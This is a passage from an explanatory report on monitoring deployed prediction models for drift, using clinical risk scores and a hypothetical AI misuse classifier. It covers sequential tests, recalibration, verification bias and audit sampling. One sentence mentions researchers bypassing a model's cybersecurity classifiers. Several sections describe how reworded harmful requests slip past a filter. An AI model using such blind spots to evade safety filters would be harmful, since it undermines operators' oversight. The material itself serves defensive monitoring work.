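A simple correction divides the 5% among all the checks. But monitoring has no planned end, so the shares must keep shrinking. If the first check gets half of the 5%, the second a quarter and so on, the 52nd check requires an excess of about 8.5 standard errors. Making each share inversely proportional to the square of the check's number reduces this to 4.2. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show that such corrections waste evidence because they treat the checks as unrelated.

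### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A different kind of test treats monitoring as a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the score is calibrated. Before each outcome arrives, she chooses a bet that would be fair if the claim were true, meaning her expected wealth after the bet equals her wealth before it. She can't borrow, so her wealth never falls below zero. If she becomes rich anyway, either she was very lucky or the score is not calibrated.

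Suppose she suspects that the odds of a true case have risen by 30%. For a case with a predicted risk of 1%, she can place a bet that multiplies her wealth by 1.3 / 1.003 = 1.296 if it is a true case and by 1 / 1.003 = 0.997 if it isn't. This bet is fair if the predictions are calibrated, because 0.01 × 1.296 + 0.99 × 0.997 = 1. After 10,000 such bets, her wealth depends on how many of the cases were true.

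| True cases | Standard errors above expected | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $0.02 |
| 115 | 1.5 | $1.24 |
| 130 | 3.0 | $64 |
| 145 | 4.5 | about $3,250 |

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a bettor who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching $c. To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as she has $c, and let r be the probability that she gets there. Her average final wealth is then at least r × c dollars. Fair bets can't raise her average wealth above $1, so r is at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even after checking every case for ten years.

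With 130 true cases, the wealth of $64 is enough for an alarm at this level. It corresponds to a false alarm probability of at most 1.6%, compared with 0.2% for a single planned test, so being able to look at any time reduces sensitivity somewhat. The bettor must also choose each bet before she sees the outcome. If she looked at the 130 true cases first and then decided to bet on a 30% increase, the guarantee would not hold.

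The logarithm of her wealth is the sum of the W values in the CUSUM, without the reset at zero. Without that reset, the betting test is slow to detect drift that begins late. After 10,000 calibrated cases with 100 true ones, the bettor has about two cents left. If the rate then rose to 1.3%, she would typically need about 16,000 more cases to reach $20, compared with about 7,000 if she had just started.

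One solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that this changes the guarantee. If each test has a false alarm probability of at most α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps, but a false alarm will probably happen eventually. The CUSUM also controls the average time to a false alarm rather than the probability of ever having one.

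### Tracking the error of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas used the betting approach and related methods to build a test that works for many measures of error, such as the share of wrong decisions and the Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome).

The operator first measures the model's error on a labeled sample from before release and calculates an upper confidence bound U, a value that the true error probably doesn't exceed. After release, the operator calculates a lower bound Lₜ on the error so far and updates it as outcomes arrive. This bound remains valid however often the operator recalculates it. The alarm goes off when

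Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the increase in error that the operator is willing to tolerate. In one simulation, a labeled sample of 1,000 cases put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error, and the tolerance was 5 points. Lₜ therefore had to be at least 7.5 points above the original measurement, and the observed error higher still.

The researchers also tested a network that reads handwritten digits on distorted images, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions they report, only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered the alarm, although it is arguably the least disruptive to a human reader. The test is not designed to detect changes that look large but leave the error about the same.

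A tolerance in percentage points would be useless for a misuse classifier. The hypothetical classifier makes 500 wrong decisions per million requests in month one and 800 in month nine, an increase of only 0.03 percentage points. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a relative version, which raises an alarm when the error exceeds U by a chosen proportion. In relative terms, the classifier's error rises by 60%, which would be easy to notice.

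Their test tracks the average error since release, so it is slower to detect drift that starts late. Suppose a model's error is 5% for its first 10,000 cases and then jumps to 15%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average doesn't exceed the 10% limit until another 10,000 cases have arrived, even if the operator knows the original error exactly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines the monitored risk as an average since the start. Starting new tests at intervals would reduce the delay.

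A newer method adjusts for harmless changes in the mix of cases. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) rank how unusual each new case is among earlier ones, giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, and bet that the ranks will not be evenly spread. In their sepsis example, a mild shift toward younger patients raises no alarm because the model predicts well for them, but a new microbe that is especially severe in children raises one.

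### Outcomes that arrive late

A monitor of 30-day mortality can't use a patient's full outcome until 30 days after the operation. Davis and colleagues left out operations from the last quarter of 2023 because their data ended before follow-up was complete.

Counting outcomes as soon as they arrive can cause a false alarm. A death may enter the record on day 3, while survival isn't certain until day 30. If a hospital began monitoring today and counted each case once its outcome was settled, every case counted in the first month would be a death. To avoid this, the hospital has to add cases in the order of their operations, each after the same length of follow-up. A similar error could affect the monitoring of a safety classifier if reviewers confirmed obvious attacks in minutes and left doubtful requests unreviewed for weeks.

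Teams can still check calibration periodically when outcomes arrive late. *Validation is not enough* recommends rolling checks of the calibration intercept or slope, and suggests that partial labels or substitute outcomes can support these checks if teams plan for them. With partial labels, choosing which cases to label is a separate problem.

### Errors that cancel

A monitor of the whole population can miss drift when groups within it drift in opposite directions. Suppose half of the 10,000 reviewed cases are requests in English and half are in other languages, and the score predicts 50 true cases in each group. If reviewers find 25 in English and 75 in other languages, the total matches the predicted 100 and the chart stays flat, even though each group's count is about 3.6 standard errors from its prediction.

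Davis and colleagues found that drift can differ between groups. Their original pneumonia model became less well calibrated for men, but its calibration stayed stable for women. It also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibrating on the whole population improved accuracy for both groups but did not eliminate the difference between them.

Drift takes longer to detect when each group is monitored separately, because small groups provide less evidence. The surgical data contained about ten times as many operations on men as on women, so if outcome rates were similar, the same relative drift would take about ten times as long to detect in women. Monitoring more groups also increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent groups and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

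In the betting test, the bettor handles this by dividing her $1 equally among the 20 groups, and the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches $20. The combined bet is still fair, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm remains at most 5%. But if only one group drifts, its five cents must grow 400-fold to reach $20.

### How much drift matters

All these methods require choosing what size of drift to look for, and Franck and colleagues advise asking experts in the field where the model is used. A poor choice can leave a chart almost unable to detect drift. At a predicted risk of 1%, a CUSUM designed to detect doubled odds tends to rise only if true cases are at least 44% more common than predicted. If there were 130 true cases instead of the predicted 100, it would tend to fall back to zero, and only a chance cluster of cases could trigger an alarm.

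Small drifts also take much longer to detect. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the excess, so if a 30% excess reaches three standard errors after 10,000 cases, a 10% excess needs 90,000. The delay therefore tends to be shortest when the drift is most harmful. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a version of this for increases in a model's error.

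With enough cases, however, even a trivial drift becomes statistically significant. If the operator of the hypothetical misuse classifier knew every outcome for a month, an excess of 2% would be about four standard errors. That excess is 14 additional harmful requests a day out of a million requests, which may not justify changing the model.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that the positive predictive value of a risk score used across the US veterans' health system declined between 2016 and 2021. It links part of the decline to a lower rate of hospitalization and death. An alarm based on positive predictive value can therefore go off even if the score ranks patients as well as before.

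A tolerance is easier to justify when it is based on the harm drift would cause. Suppose the operator expects 700 missed requests a day and decides that 50 more, about 7%, would be too many. If every outcome were known, an excess of that size would reach three standard errors in two days. If reviewers instead labeled a random sample of 10,000 requests a day, reaching that threshold would take about four months.

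## Recalibrating, revising or replacing a model

Once a monitor has detected drift, someone has to decide how much of the old model to keep. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) compares three kinds of update for clinical models. *Updating risk prediction models*, a university lecture by Feng, adds partial revision and building a new model. The options are shown here for a logistic regression with seven inputs, ordered by how much of the old model they change.

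| Update | What changes | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | All predictions move up or down together on the log-odds scale | 1 |
| Intercept and slope | The spread of the predictions changes too | 2 |
| Partial revision | A few chosen inputs also get new weights | 3 or more |
| Refit | Every input gets a new weight | 8 |
| Replacement | The inputs or the type of model change | Depends on the new model |

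Larger updates can correct more kinds of error but need more new data. The old weights contain evidence from all the patients used to build the model, and refitting them on a small sample replaces that evidence with chance patterns.

### Recalibration and temperature scaling

The two smallest updates are forms of recalibration, which adjusts the output probabilities and leaves the rest of the model alone:

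new logit = a + b × old logit

Cox used this same regression to measure miscalibration, so the estimates of a and b that describe the error also correct it. An intercept update fixes b at 1 and estimates only a.

Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 0.8. A prediction of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20, which becomes −0.5 + 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.26, so the prediction falls to 0.78. A prediction of 0.01 rises to 0.015. Predictions above about 0.08 fall and those below it rise, so the new predictions are less extreme.

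Machine-learning researchers more often use temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularized for neural networks in 2017. It divides the model's logits by a temperature T, which the developer fits to a set of labeled cases. For a guard model with two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", this is recalibration with a = 0 and b = 1/T. A temperature of 1.25 gives b = 0.8 and lowers a predicted probability of 0.90 to 0.85.

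Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't correct for a changed base rate. A prediction of 0.5 has a logit of 0 and stays at 0.5 at any temperature, and a prediction of 0.9 can't fall below 0.5. The guard model described earlier was tuned on a benchmark in which half the prompts were harmful. Correcting its prediction of 0.9 for real traffic meant lowering it to about 0.006, which requires an intercept of −7.26.

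### Why recalibration can't improve the ranking

Replacing each old logit with a + b × logit keeps the cases in the same order whenever b is positive. The AUC depends only on that order, so it also stays the same.

For a filter with a single threshold τ, recalibration does nothing that moving the threshold wouldn't do. The recalibrated filter flags a request with old score s if

logit(s) > (logit(τ) − a) / b

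With the values above, a recalibrated score exceeds the 0.5 threshold only if the old score exceeds 0.65. An operator could therefore flag the same requests by keeping the old scores and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65. Recalibration is still useful when a person or another system uses the probability itself.

Recalibration can't recover harmful requests that the classifier ranks among harmless ones. By month nine in the earlier example, the hypothetical misuse classifier gives a score of 0.0001 to 400 harmful requests a day and to 998,600 harmless ones. Recalibration on complete labels would correctly raise that score to 0.0004, but for all 999,000 requests. Flagging 100,000 of them at random would catch only about 40 of the 400 harmful ones. To catch the new wording, the developer has to refit the classifier on examples of it or build a new classifier. Anthropic built a new one after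 researchers bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers.

Partial revision can change the ranking without access to the inside of the model. Feng's version adds selected inputs to the recalibration formula:

new logit = a + b × old logit + c × x

In the earlier batch of requests that all scored 0.3, 10% of the English requests and 50% of the others were harmful. If x is 0 for English requests and 1 for the others, then setting a = −1.35, b = 1 and c = 2.20 changes the score to 0.10 for the English requests and 0.50 for the others. For neural networks, Feng also suggests retraining only the last layer or last few layers, which needs less data than retraining the whole network.

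### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

Vergouwe and colleagues show what can go wrong with a refit. A model built on 409 patients in Texas and Hamburg predicted whether a prostate cancer was indolent, meaning unlikely to cause serious harm. Indolent cancers made up 20% of cases in that group but 49% among 278 men in a Rotterdam screening program. When the researchers tested the model on the Rotterdam men, its calibration slope was 1.01 and its intercept was 2.58, so the predictions had the right spread but were much too low. By the base-rate formula, the higher share of indolent cancers accounts for an intercept of only about 1.4, so something else must have differed too.

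Changing the intercept was enough to correct the predictions. Refitting all seven weights on the same men moved the weight of one biopsy grade from −0.05 to −1.74 and changed the sign of another. Yet the AUC stayed at 0.75, and the estimated calibration slope in future patients fell to 0.86 because the refitted model fitted chance patterns in a small sample. With only the first 100 men, the slope would have been 0.76.

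Their closed testing procedure is designed to prevent this. The analyst fits all three updates to the new data and then makes up to three comparisons:

1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it doesn't fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the intercept update. If it doesn't fit significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the intercept-and-slope update. If it doesn't fit significantly better, change only those two numbers. If it does, use the refitted model.

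Each comparison uses a likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much more probable the observed outcomes are under one model than under the other. By chance, the statistic averages about 1 for each extra number estimated. In Rotterdam it was 326 in the first comparison, where chance would give about 8, so the original model needed an update. In the second it was 7.3, where chance would give about 7, so the procedure selected the intercept update. If the original model is still correct, the first comparison ends the procedure without an update about 95% of the time.

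With more data, the procedure can select a refit that barely improves the model. In a sample of 2,019 children with fever, it selected a refit for a model that predicts serious bacterial infection, but refitting raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.77. A guard model that assigns each request to one of several categories of harm would need a different version of the test, which *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* provides.

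The closed procedure relies on counting a model's weights, which doesn't work for a random forest. Sharon Davis and colleagues devised a test that uses only predictions and outcomes. It fits each candidate update to repeated resamples of the recent cases and measures the error on the cases left out. As Feng describes the rule, the analyst then picks the simplest update that is not significantly worse than the most thorough one, such as a new model. Small samples make it hard to show that a simple update is worse, so the test tends to select simple ones. In data from veterans' hospitals, it sometimes selected a simpler update than later results supported.

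A simple update can also leave a model miscalibrated if the drift is complicated. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) simulated a combined change in case mix, base rate and the effects of the inputs. After an intercept update, the calibration slope was consistently too low, with a median of about 0.75. Updating the slope as well brought the median to 0.95, but individual results ranged from about 0.72 to 1.24.

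### Scheduled and tested updates

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) uses six years of American lung transplants to compare policies for updating a model that predicts death within a year of the operation. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the years used to build the model to 13.2% afterward. In the comparison reported here, each policy could update the model every quarter, using only that quarter's patients.

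| Policy | Updates | AUC | Calibration slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 |
| Closed testing | 12 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.116 |
| Always change intercept | 24 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 |
| Always change intercept and slope | 24 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 |
| Always refit | 24 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.118 |

Lower Brier scores are better. Recalibration did best, while refitting every quarter was no better than doing nothing. A refit had to estimate 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. Closed testing chose a refit in five of the 24 quarters, which probably explains its poor slope. When the researchers updated only every two years, with about eight times as much data, refitting had a Brier score of 0.114 and nearly matched recalibration. (The AUC changes slightly under recalibration because it pools patients from quarters with different intercepts.)

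The replay also tested each update on the next quarter's patients, but a hospital would have to wait a year for the outcomes needed to make the update. Real updates would therefore have come later and probably helped less.

Policies based on Davis's test have done better. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) compared one such policy with never updating and with refitting every year, for four types of model. The test mostly recommended occasional recalibration, and the models' predictions were better calibrated than under either alternative. In a later study of kidney injury after heart catheterization, one retraining and two recalibrations, all prompted by monitoring, brought the observed-to-expected ratio to 1.01. The ratio was 0.94 with annual retraining and 0.75 with no updates.

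*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) measured how many labels an update needs. The researchers froze a score built on a 2015 survey of American students and updated it with samples from four later surveys. With 250 labels, including about 19 to 27 reported suicide attempts, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04. The intercept update beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 2,000 labels, it met the researchers' standard for close calibration in 92% to 100% of repetitions.

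A misuse classifier would need far more labels. The 2,000 survey responses included roughly 160 to 225 attempts, but harmful requests are so rare that finding as many would require labeling hundreds of thousands of randomly sampled requests.

Updating a model that hasn't drifted can make it worse. The 2015 score was already well calibrated for 2021, and small updates only added random error. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found the same in a simulation with a constant event rate, where every updating method gave worse calibration than not updating the model.

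### The case against reflexive recalibration

A statistical test can select an update that fits recent data, but it can't show why the old predictions were wrong. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* that analysts should find the cause first. They define reflexive recalibration as any mathematical adjustment made in response to miscalibration without considering its cause.

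In the main example, Hospital A builds Model X to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that the model is miscalibrated for its patients and recalibrates it, creating Model X*. The miscalibration arose because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumors differently. Which model is better depends on facts that the calibration data don't contain.

| Situation | Better choice |
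|---|---|
| Hospital A's pathology is typical and B's is unusual | X in most hospitals |
| Hospital B's pathology is typical and A's is unusual | X* in most hospitals |
| Both approaches are common | X or X*, depending on the hospital's approach |
| Three approaches are common | X, X* or a third model |
| Hospital B is about to adopt A's approach | X, even at Hospital B |

Swaminathan and colleagues say that using X* would probably cause outright harm in the first and last situations. In the first, the harm would occur when other hospitals adopted X*, which would still suit Hospital B's own patients, so only the last is a reason not to recalibrate for local use. That situation is realistic, because a recalibrated model can be out of date as soon as a temporary condition ends. Davis and colleagues' detector led to four recalibrations of the surgical models in 2020, and any that fitted only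 pandemic conditions would later have needed reversing.

Knowing the cause can also point to a different repair. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model built from a trial that recorded every family history. Doctors in ordinary practice tend to note only striking cases, such as a close relative who had aggressive cancer when young. A recorded family history is therefore a stronger predictor in their notes than in the trial, and updating the intercept would not correct its weight. When Beth Israel changed its code for heart rate, the right repair was to connect the new code to the model. Recalibrating would have made the average prediction reasonable, but the model would still have lacked the patient's heart rate.

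Recalibration can also hide bad care. At the Latin American heart surgery center described earlier, 2.5 times as many patients died as EuroSCORE II predicted. Its patients may have been sicker in ways the score doesn't measure, or its care may have been worse. In either case, updating the intercept would make the predicted number of deaths match the observed number, and a hospital that used the new score to judge its surgeons would no longer see the excess deaths.

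A model's success can also distort the data used to retrain it. If its alerts help doctors save many high-risk patients, a model retrained on the results will underestimate how dangerous those patients' symptoms are. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged) after retraining.

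### The case for updating promptly

Patients continue to get wrong predictions while researchers look for a cause. Swaminathan and colleagues themselves give the example of a heart attack model whose predictions are 20 times too low, so a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 2% and forgoes treatment. They accept that a full explanation may be impossible and that a partial one can be enough to act on. They do not compare outcomes between hospitals that investigated first and hospitals that recalibrated immediately.

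Frequent updates can work well when outcomes arrive quickly and in full. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) followed a model that predicts which children an emergency department will admit to the hospital, something staff usually learn the same day. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its calibration error nearly quadrupled. With weekly retraining, the AUC fell only to 0.838 and calibration improved. Monthly retraining did about as well.

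Updating also helped where outcomes take years to observe. *Implementation of a dynamic model* (Tanner et al., 2024) tested two procedures for updating a model of five-year survival with cystic fibrosis. Over ten years, both gave better calibration and discrimination than no updating.

A hospital can correct the intercept before it knows why the model drifted, because an intercept update is easy to reverse. It can keep the original model running silently for comparison and set a date to remove the correction unless someone has found a lasting cause by then. A refit deserves more caution, since it changes how patients are ranked and can affect some of them badly without changing the average.

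Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend doing some of the investigation before drift occurs. A team that knows about a coming software update or a new treatment guideline can prepare the affected models.

### Recalibrating a filter on its own mistakes

Reflexive recalibration is more dangerous for a safety classifier, because the classifier helps determine which labels the operator has. Suppose that in month nine, when the hypothetical misuse classifier misses 400 harmful requests a day, the operator reviews only the flagged requests and labels the rest harmless. The operator would then count 600 harmful requests a day, while the scores predict about 700.

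Updating the intercept on these labels gives a = −0.30 and lowers the score of a flagged request from 0.60 to 0.53. With complete labels, the intercept would be 0.82 and the score would rise to 0.77. The update therefore moves scores in the wrong direction when misses have quadrupled. If the operator kept a threshold of 0.55, the filter would stop flagging anything.

Refitting the classifier on the same labels could do longer-lasting damage. The 300 harmful requests in the new wording would enter the training data as harmless examples, and the classifier would learn to give that wording low scores. Retraining quickly worked in the emergency department because staff learned whether each child was admitted, whatever the model had predicted. An operator who wants the same benefit needs labels from requests chosen independently of the filter's decision.

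### Rules on planned changes

Medical device regulators have had to decide how much a maker may change a model after approval. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress exempted changes that the FDA has authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

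The FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. A maker might, for example, get approval to recalibrate a sepsis score at each hospital once that hospital has 200 new sepsis cases, and to release the update only if it passes set limits on calibration and sensitivity in a separate sample.

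The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a post-market monitoring plan and to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The article does not set a limit on calibration error or prescribe a statistical test.

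Under the Act's original timetable, these duties start in August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

The FDA's plans and Article 72 generally do not cover a chatbot's misuse classifier, because it is neither a medical device nor one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. A developer could still adopt the same practice and set its acceptance tests before retraining. For a change meant to reduce false alarms, those tests would have to include a minimum sensitivity on harmful requests, measured on examples not used in the retraining.

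## When the true outcomes are missing or biased

Control charts and calibration curves require known outcomes. Hospitals eventually learn the outcomes for most patients, but the operator of a misuse filter usually learns them only for flagged requests, so the outcomes of 999 of every 1,000 requests in the hypothetical traffic remain unknown.

Medicine has a similar problem with diseases that cause no early symptoms. A biopsy may be the only way to tell whether someone has the disease, and doctors rarely perform one on a person whose screening test was normal. Statisticians have therefore worked out how much we can learn about a test when its result determines who gets checked.

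### Checking mainly the flagged cases

Verification bias arises when true status is checked mainly for flagged cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 people, 75 of whom have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer.

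Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. Both figures are misleading, because three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy and only a tenth of those with normal scans did.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that people who were not checked have the disease as often as people with the same test result who were. If n₁ cases are flagged and n₂ are not, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of true cases among those checked in each group, then

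sensitivity = n₁r₁ / (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂)

In the example, n₁r₁ is 100 × 50/75 = 67 and n₂r₂ is 400 × 5/40 = 50, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The scan is therefore specific but not very sensitive, the reverse of how it looked before the correction.

The same correction works on the hypothetical misuse classifier. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 flagged requests and find 600 harmful, then read a random 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged requests and find 1 harmful. Among the requests they read, the classifier caught 600 of the 601 harmful ones, a sensitivity of 99.8%. But one harmful request in 10,000 implies about 100 among all 999,000, so the corrected estimate is 600/700, or 86%.

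That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single request. The 95% confidence interval for misses runs from about 3 to 557 a day, so the interval for sensitivity runs from 52% to 99.6%. The estimate would have been 100% if the reviewers had found no harmful requests and 75% if they had found two. With 100 real misses a day, 37% of such audits would find none.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case among its 435 participants would have lowered the figure to 70%. The corrected estimate from a study of heart scans, which had 32 known missed cases, was much more stable. In a simulation of 5,000 people, 10% of whom were checked, the corrected AUC usually fell between 0.58 and 0.86, although the true value was 0.75. That is about as precise as a study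 of 100 people in which everyone was checked. Checking more people helped only if it found more missed cases.

The correction also assumes that nothing except the test result influences who gets checked. Random sampling guarantees this, but user reports and keyword searches don't. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged requests from accounts they already suspected and found 20 harmful ones, applying that rate to all unflagged requests would give an estimate of about 2,000 misses a day, which is probably much higher than the true number. When several classifiers decide what reviewers see, as with a probe and a larger model, the operator needs an extended version of the correction, such as the one for three screening tests in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*.

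Reviewing both flagged and unflagged requests may not be enough if the reviews differ in quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A company would make this mistake if experts studied the flagged requests while less experienced staff skimmed the unflagged ones. Harmful requests that the staff missed would then count as correctly unflagged.

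### What a random audit costs

Detecting a change in the number of misses takes far more reviews than roughly estimating that number. Suppose misses double from 100 to 200 per million unflagged requests. Reviewers who read 90,000 random unflagged requests can expect to find 9 harmful ones at the old rate and 18 at the new one. An alarm that goes off at 15 or more harmful requests has about a 4% chance of going off when the rate hasn't changed, and about an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

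At one minute per request, those reviews take 1,500 hours. Reviewers also read tens of thousands of conversations, almost all from innocent users, which intrudes on their privacy. The calculation covers only one planned check. Weekly monitoring needs either more data or a test designed for repeated checks.

Larger changes take fewer reviews to detect. By month nine in the earlier example, misses have risen from 100 to 400 a day, and about 14,000 reviews would be enough to reveal the increase. With only 10,000, there would still be a 9% chance of finding no more than one harmful request, the same result as in month one.

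Rarer kinds of misuse take more labels to monitor. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states that the number of labels needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. If an operator wanted to monitor only requests about biological weapons and the filter missed 10 per million, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 900,000 reviews. The paper also proposes deliberately making a language model's failures more common, measuring the increased rate and using it to estimate the original one. This suits a developer studying its own model, but an operator can't make its users' harmful requests more common.

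### Sampling the near misses

Reviewers can find misses faster by reading the unflagged requests with the highest scores. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 10,000 requests just below the threshold. The rate of harm there is 0.8%, so a random sample of 1,125 of these requests contains 9 harmful ones on average, the same number as a random sample of 90,000 from the whole unflagged group. If misses double at every score, the operator can detect the increase by reviewing about one-eightieth as many requests.

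But the new wording that spread by month nine gets low scores. None of those 300 additional harmful requests would appear among the near misses, so the count would stay around 9. The operator therefore also needs a random sample of the other 989,000 requests. Detecting 100 additional misses there takes about 36,000 reviews, which is still far fewer than 90,000. However, running two tests nearly doubles the chance of a false alarm.

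To estimate the total number of misses from such a design, the operator weights each harmful request that reviewers find by the inverse of its chance of selection. A harmful request counts as about 9 if reviewers read one in nine of its group, and as about 27 if they read one in 27. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but finding one more harmful request in the thinly sampled group changes it a lot.

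*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a working system of this type for an online platform. A model's scores guide the random sampling, a language model labels the sampled content, and the system reports daily prevalence estimates with confidence intervals. So the method is practical at scale, provided that the language model's labels are accurate enough.

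### When an alert prevents the outcome

Performativity is the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes verification bias as perhaps one of its earliest recognized forms, because the test result affects whether anyone learns the patient's true status. A successful alert changes the outcome itself, as when early treatment prevents the sepsis that a score predicted.

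Suppose a score flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would fall ill, and so would 20 of the other 900. Treatment prompted by the alerts prevents half of the 40 cases.

| | If nobody acted on alerts | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
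| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 98% |

Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the outcome, stays the same because the alerts changed nothing for those patients. The other two measures get worse even though the score works as before. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, conclude that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

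*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates how treating flagged patients affects the measured performance of a published model. The simulation changed the records so that some flagged patients got additional treatment and some of those patients avoided the bad outcome. The AUC fell as treatment became more common and more effective. A hospital that blamed the model for the decline might retrain or abandon a useful model.

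Performativity can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the measured accuracy of Epic's second sepsis model by prompting the orders that helped define sepsis. They note that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the new alerts began. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the same patients would have been diagnosed without the alerts.

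### Silent running, withheld alerts and modeling the treatment

The simplest remedy is to run a model silently, so that its scores can't affect outcomes. This is harder to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions of Epic's model silently because the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

Hospitals could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy in that group. Ansari and colleagues object that this amounts to a permanent clinical trial in which some patients may get worse care. Randomization doesn't always speed up detection, either. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days, where doctors could respond by scheduling an early follow-up visit. Randomizing the visits sped up detection when risks changed for patients who got one, but slowed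 it when risks changed for patients who didn't, because randomization left fewer patients without a visit.

A hospital can check a model's calibration without withholding care by studying only the patients whom doctors chose not to treat. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that for this to be valid, the decision to treat must be unrelated to what would happen without treatment among patients with the same score, or any bias it creates must stay constant over time. In the paper's simulations, the method was slow to detect drift when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and the drift was largest in high-risk patients, because hardly any of those patients were left to observe.

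Ansari and colleagues keep all the patients and estimate how many cases the alerts prevented. If treatment lowers the risk of those who get it by 40 percentage points, and alerts raise the share of patients treated from 5% to 10%, the alerts prevent cases in 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of all patients, or 20 of the 1,000 in the table. Adding these 20 back to the flagged cases restores the positive predictive value of 40% and the sensitivity of 67%.

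This correction tracked the true values closely in simulations where the observed positive predictive value was off by as much as 65%. But it requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, and hospitals can't fully test the assumptions behind it. The correction also handles only one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes. Adding treatment to the model as another input can make the problem worse, because doctors treat the sickest patients and the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

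### What a blocked request hides

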